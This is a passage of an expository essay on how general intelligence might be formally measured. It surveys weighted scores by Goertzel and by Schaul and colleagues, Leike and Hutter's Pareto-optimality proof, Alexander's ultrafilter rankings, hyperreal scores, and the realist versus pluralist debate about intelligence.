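The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made this dependence explicit in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), which defines "pragmatic general intelligence" relative to two probability distributions, one over environments and one over goals. An agent scores highly if it achieves the likely goals in the likely environments. The examiner can choose distributions that match the situations people or practical AI systems face.

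*Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) gives an earlier example of such a choice, an "embodied communication prior" for agents that have bodies and interact socially. The prior still depends on a measure of how simple goals and environments are, but Goertzel assumes one suited to that setting. He wanted to avoid being either too mathematically general or too focused on humans.

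If the weights in such a score match how often an agent will face each task, the score is the performance its users should expect. Users can also collect evidence about the weights by observing which tasks arise, whereas no observation can show that one reference machine is the right one. But a hospital and a mining company would choose different weights and could rank the same two agents differently. Weights could also reasonably reflect how much each task matters, since rare emergencies may matter more than daily routine.

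A distribution concentrated on a few environments also favours agents that specialise in them. If nearly all the weight went to chess, Deep Blue would score very highly. Goertzel therefore adds a separate measure of how general a system is, to distinguish general AI from narrow AI.

His second definition, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", adjusts performance for the computing resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter had called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object to such adjustments for a different reason. Suppose a random agent earns 0.1 with one unit of computing time and a careful agent earns 0.9 with 100 units. Dividing reward by time gives the random agent 0.1 and the careful agent 0.009, which puts the random agent far ahead. Schaul and colleagues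 prefer to give every agent the same time budget.

### A test made of games

Schaul and colleagues restrict the environments to games, and concede that any such restriction introduces a bias and makes a test less general. But games have clear scores, run quickly and make sense to people. They also vary widely in the abilities they require. In chess the player sees the whole position, while in Battleships it has to remember earlier shots and infer where the ships are.

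The examiner generates games at random in a game description language, a notation whose interpreter turns each valid text into a playable game. Simpler games are more likely to appear. Complexity here is the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of the computing time it needs, so the examiner can calculate it. If a game includes a fixed opponent, the opponent's program adds to the complexity. Chess against Deep Blue would therefore have less weight than chess against an opponent with a short, fast program.

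The description language takes the role of the reference machine, and existing languages differ greatly. Schaul and colleagues report that tic-tac-toe takes two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but only six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. A third language, for games like Pac-Man, can't express tic-tac-toe at all, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. They want a language to cover many kinds of games, describe each one briefly, and produce few that are trivial or impossible, though they accept that these aims can conflict.

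They don't expect trivial games to distort the ranking. They think all agents will fail the impossible games and any minimally intelligent agent will master the trivial ones, so the ranking will depend on the interesting games. Their scoring rule makes this more plausible, because each agent can practise for as long as it likes within its time budget and is scored only on rewards earned after it declares itself ready.

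In the earlier two-button example, a learner that practised first could earn full reward on both button tasks, so reacting slightly faster would no longer count for more than mastering the hard task. But the specialist would still rank below the agent that always presses A, because the specialist acts at random on the easy tasks. The argument applies only when all the agents being compared can handle the easy games. Schaul and colleagues accept penalising the others, and question whether a mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes is generally intelligent.

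### Ranking agents only when one is never worse

The most cautious comparison uses no weights. One policy ranks above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a ranking doesn't favour particular environments. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the set includes all computable environments, so the comparison then ranks no policy above any other.

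The proof uses the same kind of environment that can reverse the order of two agents when the reference machine changes. Suppose another policy ranks above a policy π. It must do better than π in some environment, so the two policies must choose differently after some shared history. The environment used in the proof replays that history, then gives full reward forever for π's choice and none for any other.

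With a discount factor of 0.95 and a first difference at step 21, π finishes ahead by 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The rival therefore does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well everywhere. The environment's program needs to store only one finite history and one action, so such a program exists even if no program can compute π. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because every policy has some that favour it over its rivals.

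Buddy environments need only finitely many states, so restricting the set to finite-state machines isn't enough to let us rank agents without weights. A cut-off on size can help, because it excludes buddies that would have to store a long history. The four kinds of environment in the two-button example include too few buddies to prevent every ranking. The learner and the specialist each rank above the random agent, because they do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The other four pairs of agents remain unranked. A comparison without weights is therefore informative only after someone has narrowed the set of environments.

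Another weight-free approach is to set a standard that an agent must meet in every environment. Leike and Hutter consider weak asymptotic optimality, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best possible value to approach zero over time. This standard divides agents into two groups that don't depend on the reference machine. AIXI fails, while BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed and which explores more than AIXI, passes.

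But the best possible value depends on where the agent has ended up. An agent can enter a trap with almost no reward and still pass if it does as well as possible there. BayesExp also has to try actions that it considers very likely to reduce its reward or be dangerous. And the standard doesn't rank agents that fail it.

### A vote among environments

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* ranks two agents even when neither does better in every environment. Alexander puts the environments in an infinite list and counts each one as a vote for whichever agent earns more total reward there, or for a tie if they earn the same. He considers only deterministic agents and environments.

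Counting each environment as one vote doesn't work when there are infinitely many environments. If one agent wins in every even-numbered environment and its rival wins in every odd-numbered one, both have infinitely many votes. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, even with only three environments. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in the first environment, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

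An ultrafilter avoids both problems by specifying in advance which sets of voters win. It must follow four rules:

- The empty set does not win.
- A winning set still wins if more voters join it.
- Whenever the voters divide into two groups, one of the groups wins.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

The last rule prevents circular rankings. If one winning set puts A ahead of B and another puts B ahead of C, the voters who belong to both sets put A ahead of C, and they win too. A dictator, whose vote always decides the result, satisfies all four rules. Alexander rejects dictators because an agent could then match any other by blindly repeating the actions the other takes in the one environment that decides the result. An ultrafilter without a dictator is called free.

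In elections with finitely many voters, dictatorship is the only method that satisfies the fairness conditions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Free ultrafilters offer an alternative when there are infinitely many voters. Alexander proves that each free ultrafilter puts all deterministic agents in a consistent order, possibly with ties, and that adding another agent never changes the order of the rest.

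Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of voters can win. If one could, dividing it repeatedly would leave a single winning voter, who would be a dictator. Only finitely many environments have a complexity of 100 bits or less, so if each environment appears once in the list, the results in those environments make no difference to the ranking. This answers the objection that trivial environments dominate the score, but the results of any test that people could carry out make no difference either, because it too would cover only finitely many environments.

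The vote also doesn't depend on the size of a win. An agent gets one vote whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival in an environment or only 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by a constant gives an equivalent environment.

He also proves results about teams that act as agent A if the first observation is an even number and as agent B if it is odd. If A ranks above A′ and B above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′. This seems reasonable, but another of his theorems implies that the team always ties with A or with B, because only one of the two groups of environments, even or odd, affects the ranking. So a team never ranks above both its members, even if it combines one agent's skill in half the environments with the other's skill in the other half.

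The choice of ultrafilter determines which half has influence, and it affects every other comparison too. For any infinite set of voters, some free ultrafilter makes that set win. Two agents that behave differently each have infinitely many buddy environments, since the observations after the deciding action can vary without affecting the rewards. If the list contains all computable deterministic environments, one free ultrafilter therefore ranks the first agent higher and another ranks the second higher, just as changing the reference machine can reverse their order.

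A free ultrafilter is also harder to specify than a reference machine. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can construct an explicit example. A reference machine can be written down, even if the score it defines is incomputable.

Alexander accepts this dependence. He calls the ultrafilter a "master-parameter" that combines many arbitrary choices, including how much to discount later rewards and how much risk to tolerate. For instance, if environments can punish an agent, the ultrafilter determines whether an agent that stops after earning a modest total ranks above one that keeps playing. He suggests that different choices may measure different types of intelligence. His theorems describe what all these rankings have in common but don't identify one as right.

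### Differences smaller than any real number

Ultrafilters can also separate agents that have the same universal intelligence score. Alexander and Pedersen's 2024 paper *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes an environment called the Garden of Eden. An agent starts with a reward of 1 and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action, and nothing else affects its total.

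One agent has a 1 percent chance of taking the forbidden action at each step, and another has a 99 percent chance. After 100 steps, the first has a 37 percent chance of still having its reward, while the second has a 1 in 10^200 chance. But both chances approach zero as the game continues, so both agents have an expected total of exactly 0.

Alexander and Pedersen construct a reference machine on which this tie decides the whole score. The Garden has a complexity of 1 bit, and its dual, the copy with reversed rewards, has 2 bits. Every other environment has the same complexity as its dual, so their contributions cancel for agents that ignore rewards. The score of such an agent is (1/2 − 1/4) times its value in the Garden. That value is 0 for both agents, so both score 0, even though the first is clearly the better choice for any finite number of steps.

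Alexander and Pedersen's solution replaces the score with a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. A free ultrafilter is a collection of sets of positions, and one sequence is larger than another if the positions where it is larger form a set in that collection. They use the sequence of an agent's scores after each step. For the two agents in the Garden, the scores after n steps are 0.99^n/4 and 0.01^n/4. The first is larger at every step from the first action on, so the more careful agent ranks higher under every free ultrafilter.

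They prove that the hyperreal score is infinitely close to the ordinary one, provided the expected total reward in every environment always stays between −1 and 1. The hyperreal score can therefore break ties but never reverse an order set by the ordinary score. Using it does not change the influence of the reference machine or of trivial environments. If two tied agents alternate forever, with one ahead at even steps and the other at odd steps, the ultrafilter again decides their order.

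Discounting would also break the tie. With a discount factor of 0.95, the careful agent's total in the Garden is about 0.84 and the other agent's is about 0.05. Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge this option but think Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid discounting. They conjecture that similar ties occur on more familiar reference machines, where the scores are too difficult to calculate for the ties to be found.

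### Whether abilities fit on one scale

All these proposals assume that a single ranking of agents is worth looking for. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace this assumption to a view they call intelligence realism. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, while pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings, and that no common scale can rank them.

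Oldenburg and colleagues consider the universal intelligence score a realist measure because it adds up results from different environments. The weights determine how much success in one environment makes up for failure in another, and pluralists deny that any such exchange rate exists.

The desert ant illustrates the disagreement. It finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well on open ground without landmarks. This method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that navigated by landmarks would do much better. Pluralists conclude that neither method is better overall.

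Realists reply that an ant and a human are solving the same abstract problem, how to plan a route under uncertainty, and differ only in their methods. They add that a universal optimum can allow for different limits on time and memory. Pluralists answer that an observer imposes the description "route planning", and that the ant and the human face different problems because their bodies and environments differ.

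The universal intelligence score doesn't require the realist's claim about a shared problem. An examiner could place both navigators in a desert and a forest and record how often each gets home. But if one does better in the desert and the other in the forest, the results don't give an overall ranking without weights for the two places. Leike and Hutter's proof exposes the same obstacle, and calling both tasks route planning doesn't remove it.

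Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer helps us tell them apart. Pluralists then have to compare agents by narrower properties, such as how efficient they are in a given environment or how dangerous they are to others.

Other positions fall in between. Someone can believe in a universal capacity and still test each ability separately because no good overall measure exists yet. Goertzel (2021) argues in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that no number or list of numbers can capture intelligence as a whole, but he considers skill at achieving goals one aspect that researchers can usefully formalise. On that view, universal intelligence could be a reasonable measure of goal achievement without measuring everything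 people mean by intelligence.

Realists can also point out that language models tend to get better at many different tasks as they get larger, which realists read as progress in one general capacity. Pluralists attribute the improvement to training data that contain useful patterns for all those tasks. Either way, if one model does at least as well as another on every task in a chosen set and better on some, it ranks higher under any positive weights on those tasks.
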